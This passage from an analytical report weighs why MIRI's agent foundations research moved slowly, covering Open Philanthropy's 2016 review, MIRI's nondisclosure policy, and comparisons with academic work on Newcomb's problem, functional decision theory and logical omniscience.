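| Garrabrant and colleagues, on "inductive coherence" | Logical uncertainty | Two advisers, two outsiders | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
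| Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, on learning when feedback arrives late | Logical uncertainty | Two advisers, two outsiders | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Logical induction | Logical uncertainty | Christiano and Dewey, no outsiders | Open Philanthropy remained very uncertain |

Logical induction received no external review because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential at the time. MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano and told Open Philanthropy that it was more impressive than the older work.

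The advisers' comparison of the five results with one to three years' work by an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" gives a rough speed. If four people produced the results in 18 months, they spent six researcher-years on work that would take the student one to three years, so each worked at between a sixth and a half of the student's pace. But the five results were only a sample of MIRI's work, since it put out about ten technical papers between January 2015 and March 2016. If the rest of its work would have taken the student as long again, each researcher worked at between a third of the student's pace and the student's full pace.

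That is still slow, but the way MIRI and Open Philanthropy chose the sample probably lowered the estimate. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional employee would contribute, so it asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff. Leaving out older results also avoided a conflict of interest, because Christiano had collaborated on some of MIRI's earlier work. These choices made sense for a funder, but they make the sample less representative of the average pace of agent foundations over a decade.

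The reviewers may also have measured the wrong part of the work. Soares later agreed that the two worst-received papers were technically unimpressive, and said the team had finished the proof in one of them in less than a week. MIRI valued them because together they showed that two natural approaches to logical uncertainty were hard to combine, which helped lead to logical induction. Soares thought the reviewers had mostly judged how hard it was to turn such an insight into a theorem. He considered this reasonable, because the difficulty of reaching an insight is much harder to judge afterwards.

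MIRI had predicted before the review that reviewers with limited time would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. Soares gave the paper on late feedback only an 8% chance that external reviewers would consider it good on its own, and the one on inductive coherence 20%. If his estimates were right, the poor reception is very weak evidence. Let G be the hypothesis that MIRI was making good progress, as Soares believed, and N the hypothesis that it was not. The strength of the evidence for N is the ratio

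P(unimpressed | N) / P(unimpressed | G)

The numerator cannot exceed 1. Soares's 8% makes the denominator 0.92 for the first paper, so the ratio is at most 1.09 for that paper and at most 1.25 for the second. Someone who had thought N and G equally likely would raise the probability of N from 50% to no more than 52% after learning how the first paper fared.

A critic who argued with Soares online was unconvinced. He found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since both Christiano and Dewey had worked with MIRI before, and thought the simplest explanation was that the research was not very good. Soares was also hardly a neutral judge of what reviewers would say about strong work. Even so, if reviewers would have been unimpressed by good and bad progress alike, neither their verdict nor MIRI's correct prediction of it shows whether MIRI was fast or slow.

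MIRI rated its own progress much more highly than Open Philanthropy's review did for the same period. Four of the five results were about logical uncertainty, part of the area in which MIRI gave itself the top mark for both 2015 and 2016, but Open Philanthropy concluded that progress on the agenda had been "relatively limited". Some of the gap exists because MIRI counted logical induction, which the external reviewers never saw. The rest suggests that informed people could disagree widely about the pace of agent foundations even when they were looking at the same papers.

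Open Philanthropy's opinion then changed within about a year, largely because of the machine learning researcher's glowing review of logical induction. It had previously found nobody as qualified who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. When it granted MIRI $3.75 million in 2017, its advisers' views on balance still left it sceptical, but it was much more confident that MIRI's research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable.

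One result and one reviewer were therefore enough to change the most careful outside assessment substantially. The 2016 estimate came just before outsiders could properly judge the team's most admired result, so treating that estimate as MIRI's typical pace makes agent foundations look slower than it was. The later grant doesn't measure the pace any better, because Open Philanthropy made it on the chance that the research would prove valuable and did not revise its estimate of the pace.

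### Results that outsiders never saw

A similar review of the following years would have been much harder, because MIRI began withholding more of its research in early 2017 and made most of it "nondisclosed-by-default" in 2018. It usually made exceptions for the sake of a specific safety benefit.

MIRI gave several reasons for keeping its research private. A theory that helps people align AI systems might also help them build more powerful ones, and nobody could tell in advance which insights would do so. Researchers reported avoiding whole lines of thought because of this worry, and thinking more freely in meetings where everyone knew the ideas would stay private. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders also took time, and few outsiders seemed to benefit.

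MIRI also expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. Visitors and researchers elsewhere would give it less feedback, recruits would be harder to attract and assess, and donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. MIRI still predicted that secrecy would speed up its research overall. Outsiders cannot test this prediction without the results that MIRI kept private.

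In 2020 MIRI said it had also kept private most of the research it ran alongside the 2017 programme, including work on agent foundations. One of the missing results might have been important. While working mainly on the new directions, Soares found what he called a solution to the original version of the problem about agents and their successors, one of the central problems of the 2014 agenda. He announced this in 2018 and promised a paper, which MIRI still listed as forthcoming in May 2019.

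Leaving results unpublished makes agent foundations look slower per researcher-year, because outsiders can count the researchers but not everything they achieved. It may also make the average result look better, if MIRI's researchers tended to write up their best ideas and leave the dead ends in their notes. The first effect matters more for an argument about speed, because a private result can only add to the progress outsiders know about, unless it shows that something they had counted as progress was a mistake.

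Nondisclosure also prevented a useful comparison. From 2018, MIRI had more money than before, but its nondisclosure policy meant outsiders could check much less of its research. A sharp drop in pace would then have been some evidence that poor checkability had slowed the research. But the policy also hid the results that would have shown whether the pace had dropped.

After 2018, outsiders couldn't assess MIRI's work on agent foundations partly because MIRI had decided not to show it to them. That decision was separate from how hard the subject is to check, so blaming any resulting delay on the subject overstates how much the difficulty of checking would slow a similar programme that published its work.

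### The programme that "largely failed"

When Soares wrote in MIRI's December 2020 update that a project had "largely failed", he meant the software-heavy programme that began in 2017, though people sometimes take the remark as a verdict on agent foundations. He described the programme as an attempt to develop practical new foundations for AI systems that people could align, without relying on gradient-descent-based machine learning. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main focus, although Soares and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory behind it.

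Work on agent foundations continued. In the same update, MIRI named Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work of the year. Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming from the start where the agent ends and its environment begins. Abram Demski also highlighted an argument against causal decision theory that he considered a "large-ish" result. The team stayed at MIRI for another three and a half years.

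The mistake is easy to make, because MIRI had presented the two programmes as different attacks on the same sort of problem. In 2018 Soares warned that anyone not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either. But their differences matter a great deal for the argument about speed. In agent foundations, MIRI had needed recruits who shared its research taste very closely, and it knew how to speed up the work only with an unusual kind of mathematician. The new work, by MIRI's account, seemed to "give out its own guideposts", so good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute.

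These remarks are some of the best evidence in the record about both explanations. They suggest that agent foundations gave its researchers little feedback, which supports the checkability explanation. They also suggest that more money would have bought progress only if MIRI could find the right mathematicians, which counts against a simple version of the funding explanation. But MIRI was recruiting engineers when it wrote them, so it had a reason to stress how open the new programme was.

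The new programme then failed despite better feedback and more staff. This doesn't show that feedback and money are unimportant, because MIRI was trying to replace the foundations of modern machine learning, and a project that ambitious can fail even under good conditions. Mistaking this failure for a failure of agent foundations makes agent foundations look less successful than it was. It also makes money look less useful, because it credits agent foundations with a budget it never had.

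Soares could not tell whether the programme had failed because of "implementation failures on our part", "the inherent difficulty of the domain" or "flaws in the underlying theory". This is the confounding problem seen from inside an organisation. In the equation for research speed, the first possibility falls under team (q) and the second under difficulty (d). The third doesn't fit under any one cause. A flawed theory may be bad luck, or it may survive for years because nobody has a good way to test it, in which case poor checkability (c) is part of the cause.

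Soares had inside knowledge of only one attempt. To tell a bad theory from bad execution, he would have needed something like a second team working on the same theory, or the same team working on a different one. He did not suggest a shortage of money, which is natural because the programme received most of MIRI's growth. His doubts concern only that programme, so they are not evidence about how much money mattered to agent foundations.

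### Too slow for what?

Part of the reason Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope in 2020 was a sense that they were moving too slowly, "given our sense of how far off AGI may be" and how difficult they thought alignment was. The explanation for closing the agent foundations team in 2024 also referred to time. Neither is a measurement of speed. If W is the amount of work left, v the speed and T the time until the deadline, then a programme is too slow when

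v < W / T

A programme can become too slow even if its pace stays the same, because the time left (T) may shrink or the work remaining (W) may turn out larger than people thought. For example, a theory that needs 60 more units of progress will take 30 years at 2 units a year. That is comfortably on schedule if 40 years are left, but if only nine are left, the programme would have to move at 6.7 units a year, more than three times as fast.

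T did shrink, at least in the opinion of MIRI's staff. The 2014 agenda allowed for anything from ten years to a hundred. In 2017 MIRI still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035, but it was moderately more confident than a year or two earlier that AGI would arrive before then. MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

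A closer deadline may also reduce the value of the work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. By the time MIRI closed the team, its researchers were much closer to expecting that scenario. So pessimism about getting useful results in time could come from doubts about the work's usefulness as well as its speed.

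If MIRI's leaders were right, the two judgements still imply that v was below W / T. But nobody knows how large W is for a theory of agency, so that limit could be very high. People who read "too slow" as slow compared with other research exaggerate the shortfall, and so overstate the effect of whichever cause they use to explain it.

MIRI's account of the team's departure gives few reasons beyond the pessimism of Soares and Yudkowsky. Senior leaders considered giving the team a different research focus, or making it an independent group that would stay under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own earmarked funding, as AI Impacts did. They decided that parting ways made the most sense, but did not publicly explain why they had rejected the alternatives. MIRI praised the team for "some stellar work" and a true attempt at a crucial problem, as employers usually do when staff leave.

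By then MIRI had largely stopped trying to speed up alignment research. It was campaigning to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, to give alignment researchers at MIRI or elsewhere more time.

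## Does academic decision theory show what pace to expect?

Academic philosophers have worked on some of MIRI's questions since 1969, without a deadline. If their progress has been about as slow as MIRI's, that pace may be normal for this kind of research.

Academic decision theorists and MIRI's researchers both ask how an agent should choose when somebody has predicted its choice, or when another agent reasons the same way it does. Neither group has an experiment that could show which answer is right. But universities offer philosophers permanent jobs in many separate departments, which MIRI's researchers never had. Comparing the two groups might therefore show how steady employment affects hard-to-check research.

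The academic field is also larger. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 48 specialists in decision theory gave a view on the subject's best-known puzzle. About 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, so the departments it covered may have had roughly 200 such specialists. If each spends a tenth of the year on questions that MIRI also studied, which is only a guess, together they do about 20 researcher-years of this work annually and would match MIRI's total of 40 in two years.

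### Newcomb's problem

The puzzle is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, while box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice and left. She put the million in box B only if she expected the agent to take box B alone.

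Evidential decision theorists choose the action that would be the best news to learn they had taken. Taking one box is strong evidence that box B is full, so they calculate:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theorists choose the action with the best effects. The predictor has gone, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If p is the probability that it is already full, the values are:

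- one box: $1,000,000 × p
- two boxes: $1,000,000 × p + $1,000

Taking two boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. Evidential theorists prefer one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so the disagreement does not require a nearly perfect predictor. The predictor is a fantasy, but Spencer suggests in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection with that title, that realistic versions of the problem might arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas. For instance, a voter may wonder whether her decision to vote is evidence that thousands of similar people will vote too.

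Both sides agree that if people played the game, one-boxers would usually leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. Causal theorists such as James Joyce argue that the predictor rewards irrational people, so getting rich doesn't show that somebody chose well. Running the game thousands of times would therefore not settle the dispute, so the right answer is at least as hard to check as most of MIRI's work.

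A second case makes one-boxing look worse. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Causal theorists smoke, because abstaining cannot remove the lesion. Evidential theorists seem to have to abstain, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Some of them answer that the agent can already feel the desire to smoke, so she learns nothing more about the lesion by acting on it. But that defence can also lead them to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

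### Thirty years from puzzle to foundations

Nozick presented the puzzle as a conflict between two principles. The first is to maximise expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The second, dominance, is never to choose an option that is worse than another whatever the state of the world. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper explained the conflict by distinguishing two kinds of expected utility. One uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent acts in a certain way. The other uses the probability that the outcome would follow if she acted that way, and it agrees with dominance whenever she cannot influence the state of the world.

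By 1981 several philosophers had proposed causal theories. David Lewis argued that they were much the same and put the idea in a simple form. Let K be a hypothesis about how outcomes depend on what the agent does, and u(a, K) the value of doing a if K is true. Then:

- causal: U(a) = Σ P(K) × u(a, K)
- evidential: V(a) = Σ P(K | a) × u(a, K)

In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are that box B is full and that it is empty. The formulas differ only in whether the agent treats her own action as evidence about K.

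Causal theory still lacked a representation theorem, which is a proof that anyone whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions can be treated as maximising the theory's kind of expected utility. Evidential theorists had had one since the 1960s. Joyce published one for causal theory in a 1999 book, thirty years after Nozick's paper. He presented the two theories as disagreeing about the perspective from which people should evaluate actions, not about what is valuable.

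The argument continued in 2014, when Arif Ahmed published a book defending the evidential side. That year he also described a man who knows that Death, an excellent predictor, will be waiting in whichever of two cities the man chooses. For a small fee, the man could let a coin toss decide, which Death cannot predict. Paying would raise his chance of survival from almost nothing to a half. But if he starts out undecided between the cities, a causal theorist gives each about a 50% chance of being safe already and advises him to keep his money.

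Some causal theorists have doubts about the details of their own theory. In his blog post *Why would you do that?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls two-boxing clearly right and is unimpressed by the alleged counterexamples. He still worries about how to spell the theory out, because it requires the agent to suppose that she makes a choice she may not make, and it is unclear what that supposition should hold fixed. MIRI's researchers had a closely related problem, since they wanted a rule for what else would be different if a program's output were different. The much larger academic field had been working on a version of that problem for decades without agreeing on an answer.

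### How far did philosophers converge?

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers about many such disputes in 2009 and 2020. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary on the second survey, gives the answers on Newcomb's problem. The percentages don't add up to 100 because some people were undecided or gave another answer.

| Group in 2020 | Number | One box | Two boxes |
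|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| Philosophers in departments like those of 2009 | 470 | 28% | 43% |
| Decision theorists in those departments | 22 | 23% | 73% |

Opinion barely moved between the surveys. In comparable departments, as a share of all respondents, including those who skipped the question, one-boxers fell from 21.3% to 20.1% and two-boxers from 31.4% to 31.2%. Among those who picked a side, the two-boxing majority grew from about 59.6% to 60.8%. At that rate, it would take about another 260 years to reach 90%. But the change is smaller than the likely sampling error, so there may have been no convergence.

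Specialists agree with each other more than other philosophers do. They also seem to have moved further towards two-boxing since 2009, but only 31 of them answered that year, and only 22 in the comparable group in 2020. With samples that small, a shift of 25 percentage points could easily be chance. The survey also doesn't show why specialists favour two boxes. The arguments may persuade people who study them closely, or two-boxers may be more likely to specialise in decision theory.

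Agreement would also be a poor measure of progress if the specialists are wrong. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* describes them as "astonishingly wrong" about Newcomb's problem, a view that many people close to MIRI share. If that view is right, the field may have moved away from the truth. The commentary also considers whether academics two-box because they identify with their bodies instead of with the algorithm their brains run. The survey gives some evidence against this, because 67% of the decision theorists who answered a question on personal identity chose the psychological view, although only 18 answered.

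Chalmers used the first survey in a wider argument. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), he accepted that philosophers make progress, for example by finding new arguments and distinctions, but argued that they have not converged on the truth about the big questions as much as scientists have. Daniel Stoljar replied in *Philosophical Progress* (2017) that people confuse topics with problems. A topic such as the mind can last for centuries while philosophers solve one problem about it and move on to another, so they can disagree about today's problems even if they have steadily solved earlier ones. In 2020, 42% of philosophers surveyed thought there had been a lot of philosophical progress, 47% a little and 4% none.

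Newcomb's problem fits both accounts. Philosophers have not converged on how many boxes to take, as Chalmers would emphasise. But Gibbard and Harper explained why Nozick's two principles seemed to conflict, and Stoljar could reasonably count that as a solved problem. The remaining question is which kind of expected utility should guide choice, and nobody could have stated it so clearly in 1969.

The same choice of standard affects how fast MIRI looks. Critics who point out that it never reached a general theory of agency are using a strict standard like Chalmers's, while Soares's goal of deconfusion is closer to Stoljar's more generous one. Judging academics by the distinctions they drew but MIRI by the theory it failed to find makes MIRI look slower than it was. Both were slow by the strict standard and had some success by the generous one.

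### MIRI's approach on one case

MIRI's own decision theory developed in several steps. In 2009 Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, proposed updateless decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy, or rule for responding to possible observations, that would have looked best before she observed anything. Yudkowsky's 2010 manuscript set out timeless decision theory, in which an agent treats her choice as the output of an abstract computation that may also run elsewhere. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced in 2017, builds on both. The agent asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, taking into account everywhere that someone runs or predicts that procedure.

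The difference from the older theories is clearest in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city if the agent will pay her $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

Once in the city, a causal theorist sees no reason to pay, since the rescue is already over. An evidential theorist doesn't pay either, because she already knows she is safe, and learning that she had lost $1,000 would only be bad news. If they can foresee this in the desert, they cannot honestly promise to pay. Suppose the driver misjudges honest people and liars equally often. The expected losses are then:

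- an agent who would pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990
- an agent who would refuse: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

A functional decision theorist pays, even once she is in the city. She reasons that the driver made the offer based on a prediction of this decision. If her procedure told her to refuse in the city, the driver would probably have predicted that and left her in the desert. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason. But she smokes in the lesion case, because the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of her decision. Gibbard and Harper had argued that a rational agent could not both take one box and smoke, so a single rule that recommends both would be an advance.

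But the rule is incomplete. If a procedure tells the agent to pay, it is mathematically impossible for the same procedure to tell her to refuse, yet she has to reason about what would follow if it did. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They consider it a technical difficulty, pointing out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. Soares and Fallenstein had listed much the same problem as open in 2014. Three years later MIRI had a clearer theory that relied on this kind of reasoning, but still no satisfactory account of it.

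Academics had reached similar ideas earlier. David Gauthier argued in the 1980s that people do better if they are disposed to keep agreements with others who share that disposition, and that acting on this disposition is rational. In 1990 Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which means carrying out the plan that was best when made, even if breaking it later looks attractive. Christopher Meacham (2010) explored the idea that agents should act as they would have bound themselves to act. Wolfgang Spohn argued in a paper published online in 2011 that causal theorists should take one box, because an agent's decision situation can cause both her action and the prediction of it.

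Yudkowsky and Soares name Gauthier, Meacham and Spohn among their forerunners. They say their own contribution is a single simple rule that covers all these cases without special adjustments. In another post, Schwarz cites functional decision theory alongside McClennen, Meacham, Spohn and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based" theory. This also suggests that MIRI was working in an existing tradition.

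The academic record counts against the idea that MIRI was unusually slow at this particular kind of work. About 25 years passed between Gauthier's work and Spohn's, while MIRI and its associates took eight years to get from Dai's proposal to a full paper. The comparison is too loose to show that MIRI was faster, because the later group could build on the earlier one and nobody knows how many hours either spent.

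### Two philosophers object

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz reported that he had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, but the paper had already gone through one round, so the editors rejected it. He thought it made a significant point but fell short in clarity, argument and how it related to existing work. He also thought the theory was wrong, but treated that as separate from why academics had not taken it up.

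In one of his examples, a man must decide whether to have children. He knows having them would make his life miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. His father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the father would probably have had none. Following the theory therefore seems to require the son to have children, even though he already exists and gains nothing by it.

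William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives a starker example. An agent must take one of two boxes, and taking the right-hand one costs $100. A predictor who errs only once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left-hand box if she expected the agent to take the right-hand one. She has left a note saying that she did, so the bomb is there. According to functional decision theory, the agent should take the left-hand box and burn to death, which MacAskill considers plainly wrong.

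Defenders of the theory reply that the example describes an almost impossible event. An agent who always takes the left box meets the bomb once in 10²⁴ cases and saves $100 in nearly all the others. This policy is better in advance as long as she values her life at less than $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶. Critics answer that she chooses after seeing the note, when taking the left box means dying to save $100.

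Yudkowsky and Soares had accepted a milder version of this consequence. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and full, they still advise taking only the one with the million. They find the extra $1,000 somewhat tempting, but argue that people inclined to take it will almost always find the million-dollar box empty. Both sides can agree on every payoff in these cases. They disagree about whether to judge a choice by its results in the situation at hand or by the policy behind it, and more calculation would not settle that.

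MacAskill's other main objection is that it can be unclear whether two things run the same algorithm. Suppose two physically similar calculators display a minus sign before some numbers, but one is used in a country where people read the sign as decoration. Whether the calculators compute the same function seems to depend on their users. A small change to a predictor's method might then completely change what the theory recommends, even if her accuracy stays the same.

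Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by holding that an imperfect model of the agent weakens the connection without destroying it, so the recommendation could shift gradually. But to work out how strong the connection is in a given case, they would need an account of impossible suppositions, which they admit is missing. MacAskill's objection is therefore stronger against the current theory than against a finished version.

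### A significant advance with few supporters

Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy was more impressed. In the summer of 2017 he wrote that he was "pretty sure" MIRI's decision theory work was a very significant step forward for philosophical decision theory. He based this mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had evaluated the work seriously, partly on the absence of good objections, and a little on his own reading. He also noticed that far fewer professional philosophers supported the work than he would expect if it were so promising, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication.

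Dewey's second reason is weaker now than it was in 2017 because Schwarz and MacAskill have since published their objections. His first reason is hard to assess because he did not name the philosophers. Schwarz also gives Dewey's explanation some support, since he treated the paper's poor reception as a separate matter from whether it was correct and thought its presentation had serious problems.

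If Dewey was right, a field of specialists failed to recognise a major advance in its own subject. If Schwarz and MacAskill were right, a careful grantmaker and several philosophers mistook a flawed theory for one. Either way, informed people misjudged the work, as one would expect if decision theory is hard to check. The disagreement doesn't show that the misjudgement slowed anyone down.

Dewey did not extend the favourable verdict to MIRI's other research. He put the chance that its agent foundations work would be very helpful for AI alignment at around 10%, after allowing for other approaches. A theory can be good philosophy and still do little for alignment, so even a generous view of MIRI's decision theory is weak evidence of how much of the 2014 agenda MIRI had completed.

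### Programs that read each other's code

On a narrower question, economists, computer scientists and MIRI's researchers made progress that is much easier to measure. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two rational, self-interested players both defect. Economists and philosophers noticed in the 1980s that such players can cooperate if they are computer programs that can read each other's code. In 1988, for example, John Howard described a program that recognises when its opponent's code is the same as its own.

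Tennenholtz's 2004 paper turned this into a general theory. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs for which neither person could do better by submitting a different one. Using the payoffs from the start of this report, suppose both people submit the following program:

1. Compare the opponent's code with my own.
2. If the two are identical, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

Both programs cooperate, and each person gets 3. Anyone who submits a different program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Tennenholtz showed that similar programs can support many other outcomes, as long as each player gets at least what she could guarantee herself. But the programs are fragile, because if one person adds a blank line to her code, the two no longer match and both defect.

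Bárász and colleagues removed this weakness in 2014 with proof-searching programs such as FairBot. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, published a simpler method in 2019. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but the chain has a probability ε of stopping at every level, so it ends after about 1/ε steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program before it copies that. Oesterheld's method doesn't search for proofs, but it can be slow when ε is small.

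People at several institutions could build on one another's work here because they agreed on what an answer would look like. They could check whether a pair of programs was an equilibrium, and whether a small change in the code broke it, without first agreeing on what makes a choice rational. Since the subject is close to Newcomb's problem, this is some evidence that checkability helps. But the question was probably also easier, and people may have taken it up because they already had suitable tools from logic and game theory.

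The pace was still modest. Bárász and colleagues' paper came ten years after Tennenholtz's, and Oesterheld's came five years after that. MIRI's part of this work does not look slow compared with the academics' part, even though the academics had far more colleagues to draw on.

### Different jobs and different goals

Academic decision theorists have different incentives from MIRI's researchers. They teach, mark essays and sit on committees, so a year of employment may contain less than half a year of research. They also have no deadline, so they can spend ten years on a question they find interesting. Both facts make them look slower per year than if they worked on a problem full time, so MIRI looks faster compared with them than it would compared with full-time researchers.

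Universities also reward journal articles, and a good objection is often enough for one. A philosopher with a new counterexample to causal decision theory can publish it without offering a better theory. Publishing objections weeds out weak arguments, but it gives philosophers less reason to settle a dispute than to continue it. Academics may therefore reach agreement more slowly than the difficulty of the questions requires. MIRI's researchers had more freedom to pursue one unfinished idea for years, but fewer critics who could tell them it was wrong.

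A deeper difference is that most philosophers ask which action is rational for a person in a given situation, while MIRI wanted to know what decision procedure a machine should have. Even causal theorists accept that these questions can have different answers. If a causal theorist could commit herself, before the predictor made its prediction, to taking one box, she would do so, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box.

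Yudkowsky and Soares go further, arguing that by causal decision theory's own standard, an agent who can rewrite her decision procedure should stop using the theory for future problems of this kind. They consider this a serious flaw, while some causal theorists, including Joyce in a 2015 conversation, accept the conclusion. But if both camps would build a machine that takes one box in future cases, they agree about more than the survey suggests. Because the survey was about what to do and MIRI mostly needed to know what to build, using the survey to judge progress on MIRI's question makes the academics look slower than they were.

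MIRI's goal was also harder in one respect. A philosopher can ask readers to imagine that an agent had chosen otherwise and trust them to understand roughly what that means, but a programmer must specify exactly what to hold fixed and what to change. MIRI's researchers could therefore have moved at the same pace as academics and still been much further from their goal. Because these differences bias the comparison in opposite directions and nobody has measured them, it cannot give a reliable correction for MIRI's speed.

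The groups were also connected. Yudkowsky and Soares borrowed Joyce's representation theorem and cited decades of academic work. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented functional decision theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most respected journals in the field. MIRI had released a version in 2017. The paper belongs to both records because Benjamin Levinstein is an academic philosopher. Also in 2020, *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) described experiments at the University of Central Florida that tested functional decision theory directly against the older theories.

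This contact makes the two records more alike. If both groups adopted the same mistaken idea about what a decision theory should do, both would be slow because of it, and the academic record would add little evidence about what pace to expect. Because MIRI influenced academics, some later academic progress is also partly MIRI's own. Academic work from before 2009 doesn't have this second problem, but academics then could not have been trying to answer questions that MIRI had not yet posed.

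### What the comparison implies for funding

If one accepts academic decision theory as a comparison group anyway, it provides an example that MIRI's record lacks, a well-staffed field whose results are hard to check. If a shortage of researchers were the only thing slowing such work, this field should have moved quickly.

If the field averaged half its present size over the past fifty years, the rough figures above imply that it put about 500 researcher-years into questions like MIRI's, more than twelve times MIRI's total for all of agent foundations. That effort produced two precise theories, a set of theorems and a large collection of difficult cases, but no agreement on Newcomb's problem and no full account of what would be different if an agent chose otherwise. This makes it less likely that MIRI would have reached a general theory of agency with, say, three times as many people.

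The record of academic decision theory is only moderate evidence against the funding explanation. The estimate of 500 researcher-years could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and is small by the standards of physics or medicine. Academics also spread their effort over many small papers, whereas a well-funded team might have concentrated on one goal. More staff may well have helped, since Lewis and Joyce did work that a team of four might not have done.

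The comparison is less useful for deciding whether low checkability or difficulty slowed the research. It suggests that the funding term f in the equation for research speed is smaller than some people think, so c and d together must explain more of the delay. But the questions in academic decision theory are both difficult and hard to check, as MIRI's were. We would expect the stalemate of 2009 to 2020 if Newcomb's problem is simply very hard, but also if philosophers cannot recognise the right answer when they see it.

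## Does formal epistemology show what pace to expect?

Formal epistemologists, who study rational belief using logic and probability, are a closer comparison to MIRI than decision theorists are. Like MIRI, they have tried to work out how someone should assign probabilities to logical claims she has not had time to settle. Philosophers have published on this problem since at least 1950, and MIRI addressed it in 2016 with logical induction, its most admired result.

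### Why probability theory demands omniscience

Suppose someone asks how likely it is that the billionth digit of π is a 7. A sensible person who has not calculated the digit and cannot look it up would say about 10%. The laws of probability forbid this answer. They imply that whenever A implies B,

P(A) ≤ P(B)

because B is true in every case where A is true, and perhaps in others. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be the claim that the digit is a 7. If the digit is a 7, that is a fact of mathematics, so B follows from A and the other truths of arithmetic, which also have probability 1. B must then have probability 1 as well. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning gives B probability 0. The only permitted answers are 0% and 100%, and only someone who has calculated the digit knows which one is right.

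Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. A well-known defence of it is the Dutch book argument of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, which treats probabilities as betting prices. Someone who gives the claim a probability of 10% should be willing to sell, for slightly more than 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. If it is a 7, she is bound to lose about 90 cents. According to the argument, prices that guarantee a loss are irrational. But Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker can guarantee such a loss just by knowing a mathematical fact that the other person doesn't.

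The demand also conflicts with how people judge each other. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Richard Pettigrew (2020) describes a first-year student who has just learned to use truth tables. Her teacher asks her about the formula ((p → q) → p) → p, which is true in all four rows of its table. She is surely not irrational if she starts unsure and grows more confident with each row she completes.

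### Half a century of repairs

I. J. Good noticed the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker standard for limited reasoners. In 1967 the journal *Philosophy of Science* printed two papers on it back to back. In one, Leonard Savage complained that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π can obey the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the bet is worth. In the other, Ian Hacking suggested a solution. A Dutch book guarantees a loss in every possible world, so the argument depends on which worlds count as possible. Hacking counted every world the person had not yet ruled out. Before she has done any calculation, these include a world for each value of the billionth digit, so she may assign each value a probability of 10%.

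Daniel Garber used a similar idea in 1983 to solve another puzzle. For decades before 1915, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory allowed. Einstein's new theory explained the shift, and physicists took this as strong evidence for it. But a fact E that everyone already knows has probability 1, so learning it cannot raise the probability of a theory T:

P(T | E) = P(T)

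Garber replied that Einstein discovered in 1915 that his theory (T) implied the shift in Mercury's perihelion (E). A logically omniscient physicist would have known this as soon as she considered the theory. Garber relaxed the assumption of logical omniscience, so that "T implies E" could start with an intermediate probability and become evidence for T once someone proved it.

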